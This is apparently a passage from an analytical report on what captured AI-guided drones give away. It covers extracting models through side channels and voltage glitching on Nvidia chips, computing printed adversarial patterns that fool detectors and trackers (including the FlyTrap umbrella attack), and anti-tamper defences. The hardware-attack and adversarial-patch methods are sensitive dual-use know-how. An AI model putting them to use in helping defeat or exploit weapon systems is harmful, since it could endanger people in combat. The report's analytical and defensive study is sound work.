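In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth and colleagues recorded 15 well-known networks on a Jetson Nano, each with several sets of random weights, and trained a classifier that identified the right architecture from one recording 99 percent of the time. The conditions favoured the attack, because the researchers slowed the graphics processor to 76 megahertz, less than a tenth of its top speed, and trained and tested the classifier on the same board. The method can only identify architectures recorded beforehand. To use it on a captured weapon, an attacker would have to buy a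 matching Jetson and record the public detectors that the weapon's maker probably started from.

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held a $3 magnetic sensor near the power cable of a desktop graphics card while it processed a batch of inputs. Using classifiers trained on similar hardware, they identified each step of the network's computation from the signal and estimated its dimensions, then adjusted the estimates until neighbouring layers fitted together. This worked for networks as deep as ResNet-101, which has about a hundred layers. In a drone, the main power cable also feeds the radios and other parts, but an opponent can take the computer out and power it separately.

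The signal from the cable depends on the kind of operation and hardly at all on the numbers, so the method can't reveal weights. Learning the network's structure still helps an opponent build a better surrogate, since an attack developed on a network with the same structure is more likely to work on the original.

### Disturbing the chip to reach the key

An opponent who could extract the decryption key would not need to measure the weights one at a time. Fault injection is one way to extract it. A chip works reliably only within a certain range of supply voltage, and a very brief voltage disturbance can make it miscalculate or skip an instruction. If the skipped instruction checks a signature or locks a protected area of memory, that protection is gone. A failed attempt usually does no more than crash the computer, and someone who has the unit can restart it and try again.

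Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, 2021) used voltage glitching to attack Nvidia's Tegra X2, the processor in the Jetson TX2 module, with cheap equipment that anyone can buy. They re-enabled a start-up program that Nvidia uses for testing and disables before sale, and used it to run their own code with the highest privileges. This let them read the chip's permanent start-up code and the keys it uses to decrypt later start-up programs. Hackers had already used the same technique to break the protection of the Tegra X2's predecessor, the Tegra X1, after Nintendo built that chip into a games console.

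Nvidia repeated the experiment and confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips are vulnerable. It proposed ways to make the attack less effective, but firmware updates can't easily prevent it. According to Nvidia, all newer Tegra chips have countermeasures. Bittner and colleagues tested only the X2, so they did not check that claim. If Nvidia is right, the Orin modules in recent Russian weapons are safe from this version of the attack. A manufacturer who buys used modules from resellers may still end up with older chips.

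An opponent who reads the start-up keys can decrypt the model only if the weapon's developer protected it with a key that someone who controls the start-up process can reach. In that case, the opponent gets the complete file, exact in every layer, and avoids the problems of depth and noise. On a chip without countermeasures, fault injection is therefore a greater danger to a whole model than side-channel measurement.

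### What a crash leaves to work with

None of these experiments used a damaged board, so any judgement about whether the attacks would work on wreckage has to start from what they require. The table assumes that the owner encrypted the storage.

| What survived | What an opponent can still try | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and drive, with the key on board | Bench testing, measurement, fault injection | Time and skill |
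| Computer and drive, but the crew loaded the key before launch and it vanished with the power | Copying the encrypted drive | The computer can't decrypt the model, so there is nothing to measure |
| Drive only | Copying it and keeping the copy | The key was in the dead chip |
| Computer only | Fault injection, to look for keys | The model was on the lost drive |
| Neither | Identifying the parts | No model and no key |

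Side-channel extraction is the most demanding of the methods in the table, because it needs a computer that can run the model millions of times. A Jetson module with a cracked chip or damaged memory is useless for measurement, but damage outside the module matters less. A technician can move an undamaged module from a broken carrier board to a new one of the same type. The weapon's software might not start without its camera or flight controller, in which case the technician would have to simulate them.

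An opponent with many wrecks has better odds than those in the table. If every drone of a type uses the same key, extracting it from one chip unlocks all the drives the opponent has collected from that type, including those from drones whose computers burnt. If each drone has its own key, the chip and the drive must come from the same wreck. Either way, one drone with both parts intact is enough for each version of the model, and a drone that runs out of fuel and lands in sand, as the Geran-3 did, may be in that condition.

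Ten days of recording and weeks of analysis may also take longer than a model stays in use, if its owner retrains it often. Any unit that works well enough for side-channel measurement can also be queried on a bench, and a thousand queries may be enough to fool a simple classifier. BarraCUDA, by comparison, recorded millions of runs to extract a fraction of one network. An engineer who has a single working drone and wants to fool its successors soon would probably start with queries.

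## Turning a captured model into a countermeasure

An army that recovers an AI-guided weapon mainly wants to protect its own vehicles and depots from the next weapon of that type. The model's weights are the hardest part to recover from a wreck, but the army can get some protection without them.

### Protection without the weights

The class list takes the least work to exploit, because an opponent who reads it knows which objects to hide. The Ukrainian ZIR module recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, so a Russian unit that read its list would know that moving ammunition in a minivan is no protection.

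The camera and the model's input size determine how big a painted pattern has to be. Suppose a camera covers 80 degrees from side to side and the software scales its picture to 640 pixels across. From 100 metres up, the picture spans about 168 metres of ground, so one pixel covers 26 centimetres. A 4.5-metre car is 17 pixels long, and a printed sheet a metre wide is four pixels wide, which is too few to carry any detail. From 30 metres, the car is 57 pixels long and the sheet 13 pixels wide. An engineer can work this out from the camera's data sheet and the input size, without examining the network's internals.

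A team with a working unit can test nets, decoys and paint by hand, but only tests ideas that someone already had. The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a way to automate the search for paint patterns. The attacker paints a simulated vehicle in many patterns, records the detector's score for each, and trains a second network to predict the score from the pattern. The attacker then uses the second network to find the pattern with the lowest predicted score. This method requires many queries and access to the detector's scores, but not its weights.

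### Computing a pattern from the weights

An attacker with the weights can calculate which way to change each part of a pattern. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, did this for a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. The calculation is a loop:

1. Take an aerial photograph and paste the current pattern onto the roof of each car.
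2. Change the pattern's size, rotation, brightness and contrast at random.
3. Scale the photograph to the detector's input size, run the detector and note its highest objectness score, which is its confidence that a box contains any object at all.
4. Compute how that score would change with each pixel value of the pattern, move the pattern a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and start again with another photograph.

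In the fourth step, Woo and Lee lower a sum of three terms:

$$L(P) = \max(S) + 0.01 \cdot \mathrm{NPS}(P) + 2.5 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P).$$

The first term is the highest objectness score. The second, the non-printability score, grows when the pattern $P$ uses colours that a printer can't reproduce. The third, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. From a distance, the first row blurs into grey, but the second still shows a dark half and a light half.

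The random changes in the second step make the pattern work from more than one viewpoint. Suppose one pattern lowers the score by 0.9 at one distance and has no effect at two others, while another lowers it by 0.5 at all three. The average reductions are 0.3 and 0.5, so averaging over random views favors the second pattern. Specialists call this method expectation over transformation.

Covering a whole vehicle is harder than putting a flat sheet on a roof. Researchers wrap the pattern around a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle and render it from all sides. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested its patterns in a driving simulator from 1,440 directions, at eight elevations between 0 and 60 degrees and every second degree around the car.

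Woo and Lee also added simulated snow, rain and fog to the calculation and concluded that this doesn't help, but their figures give different answers depending on the measure. Patterns computed without weather reduced the detector's confidence more, while those computed with weather caused a larger drop in mean average precision in all six comparisons. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right.

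### What happened when they printed the patterns

Woo and Lee printed their patterns on paper and filmed three cars from above. They laid one print, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, on the car's roof and the other, made up of strips 3.2 metres long, around the car. In digital tests, the strips had worked better, cutting the detector's confidence by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for the roof print.

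Outdoors, the roof print worked better than the strips. From a height of about 40 metres, it cut the detector's score to between 20 and 34 percent of its usual level, even on moving cars. The strips cut it to 43 percent in one test and 75 percent in another. From a drone at 60 metres, a roof print in the shade cut the score to 21 percent, but two in direct sunlight cut it only to 51 and 75 percent. The paper's abstract quotes only the 40-metre results for the roof print, which makes the pattern seem less affected by distance and sunlight than it was.

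A pattern that lowers a detector's score for a car doesn't necessarily hide the car. If the detector normally gives the car 0.9 and the pattern cuts that by 80 percent, the score is 0.18. A program that ignores anything below 0.25 would miss the car, but the tracker in Drexel's SCOUT drone keeps boxes with scores as low as 0.06, so the drone could keep following it. The opponent needs the threshold from the weapon's code to know whether the pattern will work.

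Results from other recent tests vary widely. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) covered a 1:18 scale model car with printed film and reported success rates of 66 to 73 percent against three groups of detectors. A model car avoids the main difficulties of a real one, such as its size and the distance to the drone. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) computed printable patterns for the hulls of uncrewed boats and tested them on camera images. With full access to the detectors, the patterns made a small YOLO detector miss 6 of 33 boats and a large one miss 8 of 35. They never made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless.

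### How much the weights add

The value of captured weights depends on how much worse the attacker would do without them. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, measured this for a small image classifier. They trained it to sort pictures into ten everyday classes, and it reached 73 percent accuracy. They then attacked it five times with the one-step formula, giving the attacker less information in each of the later attacks. An attacker without the weights trained a surrogate model.

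| What the attacker had | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The weights | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

The attacker lost only ten points by guessing the model entirely, but this probably makes guessing look easier than it is. The pictures were only 32 pixels square, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that the dataset was so uniform that any surrogate would resemble the original. The attacker could also change every pixel, unlike someone painting a vehicle.

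Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a comparison closer to the battlefield in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They computed patterns on two or three public detectors at once and tested each pattern on all three, so some patterns were tested on a detector that had not been used to make them. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision on a standard set of photographs, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

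| Detector under attack | Plain grey patch | Pattern made without this detector | Patterns made with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 58.9 | 28.2 | 22.9 to 33.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.0 | 33.9 | 28.3 to 29.4 |
| SSD | 56.9 | 32.1 | 21.0 to 30.7 |

Having the target detector when making a pattern helped in most cases, but usually by less than the difference between a computed pattern and a grey patch. One pattern made with YOLOv5 did worse against it than a pattern made without it. Zhu and colleagues pasted these patterns into photographs digitally. They also printed some, but show only sample pictures of the results.

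The gap was wider in the test with boats. The miss rate fell from around 20 percent to between 5 and 8 percent when the patterns were tested on a transformer, a type of network not used to make them. The lower rates amount to only two or three images, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a surrogate seems to work much better if it belongs to the same family as the real detector, and an opponent can often learn the family from a file name.

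### FlyTrap

In *FlyTrap*, a paper for the 2026 security conference NDSS, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used umbrellas to attack flying camera drones that follow a person. The user marks the person in one frame, and a neural network called a tracker draws a box around the same person in each later frame. The drone keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size, so if the box shrinks, the drone flies closer. The attacker opens an umbrella with a pattern that makes the tracker draw a small box on part of the umbrella.

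Simple camera geometry shows how far the drone will come. An object of size $s$ at distance $d$ appears in the picture with size $fs/d$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. At the starting distance $d_0$, the box around a person of size $s_h$ has size $fs_h/d_0$. The person then opens an umbrella of size $s_u$, and the tracker's box covers only a fraction $r$ of it. The drone stops approaching when the box is back to its original size:

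$$\frac{f s_u r}{d} = \frac{f s_h}{d_0}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{s_u}{s_h}\, r\, d_0.$$

If the umbrella looks as big as the person and the tracking box covers half of it, a drone that started at 12 metres stops at 6. To bring the drone within half a metre, the box must shrink to about 4 percent of the umbrella. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated the approach, rendering the umbrella at ever shorter distances and requiring a smaller box at each. The resulting pattern contains smaller and smaller shapes.

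They first tested this with the weights of four public trackers. On video, they counted how often the tracker's box was small, confident and inside the umbrella, and averaged the result over a range of thresholds. The cascade patterns scored 53.6 percent and simpler computed patterns scored 33.9 percent. An umbrella with a photograph of the attacker, which takes no mathematics to make, scored 36.0 percent. With a different person in a different place, the photograph's score fell to 12.6 percent and the cascade patterns' score fell to 34.0 percent.

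The researchers then printed umbrellas and built their own tracking drone around a Jetson Orin Nano. For safety, someone carried the drone and walked forward until the tracker's bounding box had returned to its original size. They did seven runs with each umbrella, starting between 6 and 12 metres away. The cascade patterns brought the drone within half a metre every time, while the simpler patterns never did. The paper also reports 100 percent success at bringing the drone within 9 metres, but some of those runs started closer than that.

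The results were much weaker without the weights. On trackers not used to make the patterns, the cascade patterns averaged 4.0 percent and the simpler ones 13.1 percent. The best single pattern, which Xie and colleagues computed on a tracker called MixFormer, averaged 18.2 percent. It looks roughly like a standing person, which may be why it worked on other trackers.

That pattern nevertheless worked on three commercial drones whose software they couldn't see inside. They flew each one ten times.

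| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Within 9 m, close enough for a net gun, in 60% of flights; within 6 m in 30%; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in 80% |

None of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, so covering the person doesn't by itself explain the effect. However, the sample is small, and six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate of about 26 to 88 percent.

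FlyTrap suggests that a captured model is less valuable to an opponent who also has a working unit to test on. Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and the researchers found out which by flying drones they had bought. An opponent with a working unit could likewise compute a batch of patterns on public models, test them, and keep whichever one works. Even a transfer rate of 18 percent on video is enough if the attacker can test first.

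The weights still gave far more control. With them, the umbrella drew the drone all the way in from 12 metres, whereas in the tests without them, the one drone that started at that distance never came close enough to crash. The weights also let Xie and colleagues add conditions to the calculation, such as requiring the tracked box to keep a human shape. One published defence, which raises an alarm when a tracked box doesn't behave like a pedestrian, flagged 60.7 percent of the ordinary attacks but only 2.8 percent of those that met this condition.

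The attack would suit an army that wants to pull down a reconnaissance drone, but it would be of little use against a drone that dives on its target, since that drone is coming closer anyway. Against a weapon like the Bumblebee, which follows a target the pilot has picked, a pattern that moves the box off the target would be more useful.

### Reusing the model and inferring its training data

An opponent with the weights can run the model for its own purposes without computing any attack. It could put a captured detector into its own drones, but the detector was trained to find the opponent's vehicles, so it would need retraining, and retraining a public detector may be just as easy. Testing its own vehicles against the detector is more promising. The opponent can run thousands of aerial photographs of them through the model and list the backgrounds, seasons and angles in which the detector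 misses them. Drivers can then use these existing blind spots by choosing where to park.

According to the NIST taxonomy, the weights may also reveal something about the training pictures. In the simplest method, an opponent checks whether a particular photograph was probably among them by measuring the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for pictures it has trained on. That works only for photographs the opponent already has. Recovering unknown pictures from a small detector is much harder, because it has little room to store them. The collection of overhead car pictures that Woo and Lee used holds more than 25,000 images, or about 4.9 gigabytes uncompressed, while the racing drone's detector takes up 6.4 megabytes.

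Training data is valuable to an attacker because the owner may reuse it. If the owner replaces a captured model with one trained on the same pictures, an opponent who has those pictures can build a good surrogate for the replacement. In RAND's test, an attacker with the data and the architecture did almost as well as one with the weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise the Pentagon to protect its training data as well as its models' parameters. But an opponent is more likely to get the data by breaking into a server than by analysing a drone.

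### Doubts about battlefield use

RAND's physical experiment is the strongest reason for scepticism. The researchers drove a Jeep through forest and desert, with printed patterns on the vehicle and on the ground, while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They knew everything about the three detectors they were trying to fool. The patterns had cut detection almost to zero on the computer, but they worked only partly on the real Jeep, for example by making the detector mark one vehicle as two. Above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them.

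Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a surveillance aircraft films from much farther away, so the pattern would have to be the size of a football field. They considered it infeasible to protect a moving vehicle. Even if the pattern worked in 99 percent of frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second would still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, often enough to plot its route.

These arguments are convincing for the case RAND studied, in which the US military searches for an important target with cameras, radar and radio interception, and people review what the software finds. A small attack drone may have one camera and nobody reviewing what it detects, and it has to fly close to its target. Woo and Lee's roof prints worked on moving cars from 40 metres, above the height at which RAND's patterns failed. At the V2U's cruising speed of 60 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 40 metres in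 2.4 seconds, which is very little time but may be enough for the pattern to spoil its aim.

The argument about frames also applies differently to an attack drone. SCOUT drops its target after half a second, or 24 frames, without a valid detection. A drone with the same rule would lose a vehicle that it detected only once every 3.3 seconds. But RAND assumed the 99 percent figure for the sake of argument. If the pattern hides the vehicle in 90 percent of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of 24 misses in a row is $0.9^{24}$, or about 8 percent. At 70 percent it is about 0.02 percent. In practice, a run of 24 is more likely than these figures, because neighbouring frames look alike and misses cluster, but it is still unlikely for a pattern that hides a boat in only one image out of five.

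RAND's other objection is that simple tricks often work better than computed ones. The researchers tested this on a system that identifies speakers by voice. Its accuracy was 82 percent on clean recordings and 70 percent after a sophisticated computed attack. Adding static lowered it to 56 percent, and slightly reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers had computed the attack for a speech-transcription system.

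Woo and Lee's figures are better evidence for plain covering. Their detector's mean average precision was 56 with the car uncovered, 20 with a random pattern on the roof, and 6 with the computed pattern. Most of the drop therefore came from covering part of the car. This supports the approach of the people in Zaporizhzhia who hung sheeting around propane tanks without seeing the drone's code. The further drop from 20 to 6 still has value, since a single detection may be enough for a drone to strike.

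Simple tricks can also stop working quickly. When RAND simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, a detector's score fell from 57 to 32, but retraining it on images with reflectors raised the score to 56.

An opponent may not need to capture anything to build a surrogate. If the Molniya drones do run YOLOv5, an opponent can train the public version further on photographs of propane tanks. RAND's "architecture only" attacker was in a similar position and did nearly as well as one with the weights, so copying the weights from a captured drone would make the attack somewhat stronger. Capturing a drone helps more by letting the opponent check whether a pattern works before relying on it, and a working drone is about as good as the weights for that.

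*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) objects more broadly that breaking into the software around an AI model is often more practical than attacking the model mathematically. It assumes that the attacker can reach the software. The Molniya drones had no radio link, so in flight their camera was one of the few ways to influence them.

*VFACamou* (2026), which designed camouflage clothing against drone cameras, notes that adversarial patterns are hard to use because people notice them easily. A truck in bright blotches might escape an autonomous drone but attract the attention of a drone pilot. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tries to avoid this by building its patterns from a fixed set of colours, as ordinary camouflage does. The paper explicitly makes no claim of stealth in the field, because nobody has yet tested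 how well the colours print, how the fabric folds or how people react to the pattern.

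## Limiting what a captured weapon gives away

Someone who computes a camouflage pattern from a captured model can count on it only until the weapon's owner changes the model. The owner can also try to keep captors from getting the model by using design features called anti-tamper. *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), the Department of Defense directive on these features in American weapons, defines them as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" exploitation. Delay can be enough for an onboard model, since the model has to stay secret only while it is in use.

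### Loading less

The easiest measure is to put less on the weapon. A drone that has to recognise targets under jamming needs its detector on board, but not the files left over from development. YOLOv5's conversion tool leaves a readable ONNX copy beside the compiled model, and a developer can delete it with one command. The drone doesn't need the class names either, because its program can use "class 3" where the developers' list has "propane tank". An opponent could still find out what class 3 is by showing pictures to a captured unit, but only if the unit works.

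The terrain images a weapon carries can also be limited to its route. A square region 100 kilometres on a side covers 10,000 square kilometres, while a strip two kilometres wide along a 40-kilometre route covers 80. The strip still reveals the route and the direction of the launch site, but not what else the owner has photographed.

None of this adds parts or weight, but it takes more labour, because someone has to prepare a separate drive for each mission instead of copying one image to every drone. Removing the logs also deprives engineers of the record they need when a drone comes back faulty. In practice the measure fails when someone in a hurry copies the whole development folder because that version is known to work.

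### Encryption and the place of the key

Encryption protects the files that must be on board. They are stored encrypted on the drive, and the software decrypts them at start-up with a key, typically a secret number of 256 bits. This adds no weight and hardly any delay. Even at 100 megabytes a second, decrypting the racing drone's 6.4-megabyte detector takes 64 milliseconds, once per flight. How well encryption protects the files depends mostly on where the key is.

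| Where the key is | Can an opponent read a copied drive? | Does a captured unit still run the model? | Price for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same drive | Yes, after finding the key | Yes | None |
| In the chip, the same for every drone | Only after breaking one chip, which opens every drive of that type | Yes | One extra step in production |
| In the chip, different for each drone | Only after breaking the chip from that drone | Yes | A technician can't move a drive to another drone without encrypting it again |
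| In working memory, loaded by the crew | Not once the power has gone | Not once the power has gone | Key handling at the launch site, and a drone that can't recover from a restart |

A manufacturer can encrypt a model with a key stored in the chip by permanently altering tiny fuses, and can set up the chip so that only software with a valid signature may use the key. Breaking in then takes an attack like the voltage glitches that worked on Nvidia's older Tegra processors. But the chip decrypts the model for its own software no matter who holds the drone, so anyone who switches on a captured unit gets a running detector. This encryption stops an opponent from copying the files, but it doesn't prevent bench testing or side-channel measurement, although nobody has yet extracted a whole realistic model through side channels.

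A key that the crew loads before launch, and that the computer keeps only in working memory, blocks all three. But if a jolt interrupts the power in flight and the computer restarts, the drone loses the key and can no longer run its detector. Crews also need to keep a device holding the keys close to the front, where an opponent may capture it too. And the scheme gives no protection if the drone lands softly with its battery connected and its computer still running.

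### Erasing, exploding and infecting

For protection in that case, the drone has to detect its own capture. A switch under the lid, a fine wire mesh around the circuit board or a sensor for hard impacts can trigger an erasure. Erasing is much quicker if the storage is encrypted, because the drone then only has to overwrite the key. Overwriting a 128-gigabyte drive like the V2U's at 100 megabytes a second takes about 21 minutes, while a 32-byte key takes a tiny fraction of a second.

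The parts for an erasing circuit cost little and weigh a few grams, but the circuit needs its own battery to work after a crash, and someone has to replace that battery in drones stored for a year. The trigger also has to distinguish a capture from a hard landing or a repair. If it is too sensitive, the owner's technicians accidentally wipe their own drones. If it is not sensitive enough, or a fault stops it, the data survive, as some of the RQ-170's apparently did.

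GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a review by the US Congress's audit office, gives software encryption and protective coatings as examples of anti-tamper techniques. A coating is a hard layer over the chips, ideally one that tears off their connections when someone tries to remove it. It makes the board harder to read, but also harder to cool and repair.

An attack drone already carries an explosive, so self-destruction needs only another trigger. The Molniya that Beskrestnov described had one under its top cover, but Ukrainian officials still got the files from Molniya computers, either because they defused the circuit or because some drones lacked it. Such a trigger also endangers the owner's technicians and anyone who picks up the drone. In January 2026, Ukrainian soldiers found a Russian "waiting" drone under a road's anti-drone netting. These drones sit beside a road until a target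 passes. Шевченко reports in *Під час знешкодження дрона-«ждуна» військовим стався вибух* that the drone exploded when one of the soldiers tried to disarm it. Beskrestnov, who published video of the incident, warned everyone except trained sappers to keep away because such drones often contain traps. The video doesn't show whether a trap or the ordinary fuse set off the explosion. The same report describes how a ground robot of Ukraine's 93rd Brigade avoided both risks by disabling a waiting drone, probably by driving over its fibre-optic control cable.

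Ukraine is said to protect some of its drones with malicious software instead. According to a Russian drone-training channel quoted by dev.ua, one kind is stored in the drone's "black box" and burns out the USB port of a computer connected to it. The trade site DroneLife describes two more, one that blocks new firmware and one that takes over a reused drone or reveals its new operator's location. In a *Forbes* analysis summarised by Euromaidan Press, the defence correspondent Vikram Mittal concluded that the malware stops Russian forces from studying the drones to develop countermeasures.

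That is probably too strong. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* notes that the claims rest on a video that appears to come from Russian sources, and Russian trainers have their own reasons to scare soldiers away from plugging in unknown drones. Even if the claims are true, the malware would mainly stop a soldier with a laptop from reusing a drone. A laboratory can remove the memory chip and read it on a disposable machine.

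### The Dive-LD that Iran recovered in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had trapped an American uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian media identified it as a Dive-LD, made by the US company Anduril. It is 5.8 metres long, can work for up to ten days without returning to base and costs about $2.5 million, according to Military Times. In *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model*, Sutton (2026) compared Iran's photograph with the design and found that small details such as the flood holes, fastenings and transparent mast matched.

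US Navy Captain Tim Hawkins, spokesman for Central Command, confirmed that the American military had lost an underwater drone. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*, quotes him as saying that it had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while surveying the region's waters. He said the drone was an older model that had gathered no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar.

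Hawkins' statement mentions data and sensors but not the software that lets the vehicle work for days without an operator. A vehicle on a survey also records data, and even unclassified measurements of the seabed would show Iran which waters the Americans cared about. The lost vehicle may have been "older" in the sense that it was an early version, but the type had been with the Navy for less than two years. In a December 2024 caption, the Navy called the Dive-LD its newest large underwater vehicle, and Malyasov (2025), in *US Navy receives first Dive LD drone submarine*, reported the first delivery in April 2025.

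Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Military Times that Iranian engineers "could definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems", but that the software has built-in defences. This fits Iran's record with the RQ-170, whose outline it copied without showing that it had read the flight software. In the Molniya case, by contrast, anyone who had the drive could read the software, and the airframe was plywood that nobody needed to copy. The article doesn't describe the defences Clark is relying on, so readers can't judge how well they would protect the software.

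Iran's embassy in Ghana joked on social media that the Guards had found the vehicle fully intact and "still blinking like an idiot". That is poor evidence, but if the lights were on, the computer may have had power too, and keys in its working memory could have survived. In his remarks to Vincent, Hawkins mentioned no attempt to erase the storage or retrieve the vehicle during the day or more that it drifted.

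Iranian state television presented the capture as more valuable. Press TV's *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026) lists advanced technology, navigation data and seabed intelligence among the things the drone could expose. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute more modestly expected the Guards to use it to improve their own designs, and Sutton thought Iran might share it with Russia or China. The drone's navigation data would go out of date as the Americans changed their routes, but a pressure hull that works at 6,000 metres stays useful.

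Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, replied that the company had planned for this. He called the Dive-LD a "mass-produced attritable submarine", meaning one that its owner can accept losing, according to Binnie's *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*. Luckey said that the vehicle had worked for thousands of hours in the region and that Anduril had designed it for places where capture is an expected possibility. That is a fair defence of sending it there, but it doesn't address what was in its computer.

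### Destroying or guarding the wreck

After a loss, the owner can try to reach the wreck before the opponent does. In 2022 the US Navy recovered a Saildrone, a small uncrewed sailing vessel, by sending a patrol ship and a helicopter after an Iranian ship began towing it away. In 2011 American officials considered a raid on the RQ-170 but dropped the idea because Iran could have called it an act of war. That objection mattered much less in September 2026, when the two countries were already fighting, but a three-tonne vehicle adrift near Iran's coast may not have seemed worth risking a crew.

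Russia went furthest with its S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth drone it had been developing for ten years. On 5 October 2024 the S-70 flew west over the front line, and the crewed Russian Su-57 fighter flying beside it shot it down with a missile. UK Defence Intelligence judged that the Russians had lost control of the drone and didn't want Ukraine to capture it (Kostina and Kizilov, 2024, *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone*). The Independent reports that Russia soon launched an Iskander ballistic missile at the crash site to destroy the wreckage.

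Ukraine still recovered parts of the S-70. The drone came down about 16 kilometres from the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims*, and a few hours later photographs showed that large pieces were already gone. TWZ's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) explains that Ukraine had to hurry because Russia would surely strike the wreck if it could locate it, though Russia usually takes a long time to strike after a sighting. In the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*, an aviation expert says that pictures of the crash site show the drone's stealth was limited, because the engine nozzle is round and the skin is full of rivets. He thought the wreck might also reveal whether the drone has its own radar for finding targets or whether its ammunition carries pre-programmed coordinates.

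Shooting down one's own drone is an unreliable way to destroy its onboard model. An air-to-air missile breaks up the airframe, but the memory chip that holds a detector is the size of a fingernail and may land intact in a piece of fuselage. Russia fired two missiles at its own drone and still lost the wreckage. Few armies would try this with a drone that cost less than the missile.

### Cutting off the credentials

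Revoking a lost drone's keys takes very little work if the owner has given each drone its own credentials for the radio network, the mobile-phone network or any server behind them. When a drone fails to return, the owner deletes its entry from the list of valid credentials. If all drones share one key, the owner has to load a new one into every drone and ground station, and some of them can't communicate with the others until all of them are updated.

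Revoking a captured weapon's credentials closes access to systems that are still running. It can't recover files the opponent has already copied, and the old storage key still opens the captured drive. A drone without a link, like the Molniya, has no credentials to revoke. The owner of a V2U-type drone can cancel its SIM card, and should do so for every lost drone, even those the pilot believes exploded, since the pilot may be wrong.

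### Replacing the model before the countermeasure arrives

Once an opponent has read the model, the owner can only try to make that knowledge out of date. The best figures on the pace of this race come from the Ukrainian institution that takes apart recovered drones. Its researchers told the Kyiv Independent that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can introduce a further modification after two or three. At those rates, Russia could make one to three modifications by the time the countermeasure is ready. The researchers call the interval a "window of opportunity" for Russia.

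These estimates come from a few anonymous specialists who also complain of having too little equipment, so they may be too pessimistic. A modification doesn't always defeat the countermeasure in progress. A drone with a new jet engine and an old satellite receiver, for example, is still vulnerable to jamming. Fielding a change in large numbers also takes longer than introducing it. The institution had its jet-powered Geran-3 months before such drones came in large numbers. A defender who starts work on the first wreck, and guesses correctly that the change will spread, therefore has longer than those two or three months.

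All of these numbers are for hardware. Both sides can move faster in software. Someone with the weights of a small detector and a few thousand aerial photographs can compute a pattern in days, though printing it and fixing it to every truck takes longer. The weapon's owner can train a small public detector in about a day on one good graphics card and carry the new file on any memory stick. Collecting labelled pictures and checking that the new model isn't worse than the old one takes longer, so Zvook's week of gathering recordings for a new drone type is probably closer to the true pace than the day of training.

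A simple sum shows what decides the race. Let $R$ be the number of weeks for which the owner keeps one model in service, $a$ the weeks until the opponent first recovers it, and $c$ the weeks from recovery to a countermeasure in use. If the countermeasure works on that model alone, it is useful for

$$u = \max(0,\; R - a - c)$$

weeks. With a first capture after one week and a countermeasure three weeks later, an opponent gets sixteen useful weeks from a model that stays in service for twenty, four weeks from one that stays for eight, and nothing from one that stays for four. Encryption and erasure lengthen $c$. Flying less often over enemy territory lengthens $a$, which is seldom an option.

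Expendable drones make it easier for the owner to replace an old model. Each drone flies once, so the owner can put the new model on the next batch without recalling the others. A unit that launches ten a day uses up a stock of 300 in a month. A vehicle like the Dive-LD, which had worked in the region for months, may carry an old model for as long as it stays at sea, unless the owner updates it between missions.

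The formula assumes that a pattern stops working when the model changes. This is the weakest point in the owner's case, because an old version of a model is an excellent surrogate for the new one. In RAND's test with small pictures, an attacker who trained a separate copy with the same architecture and data did almost as well as one who had the weights. An opponent who captured last month's model is in roughly the same position as the attacker with the copy if the owner has since retrained the same network from scratch on the same pictures. If the owner only continues training the old weights on some new pictures, the model probably changes even less.

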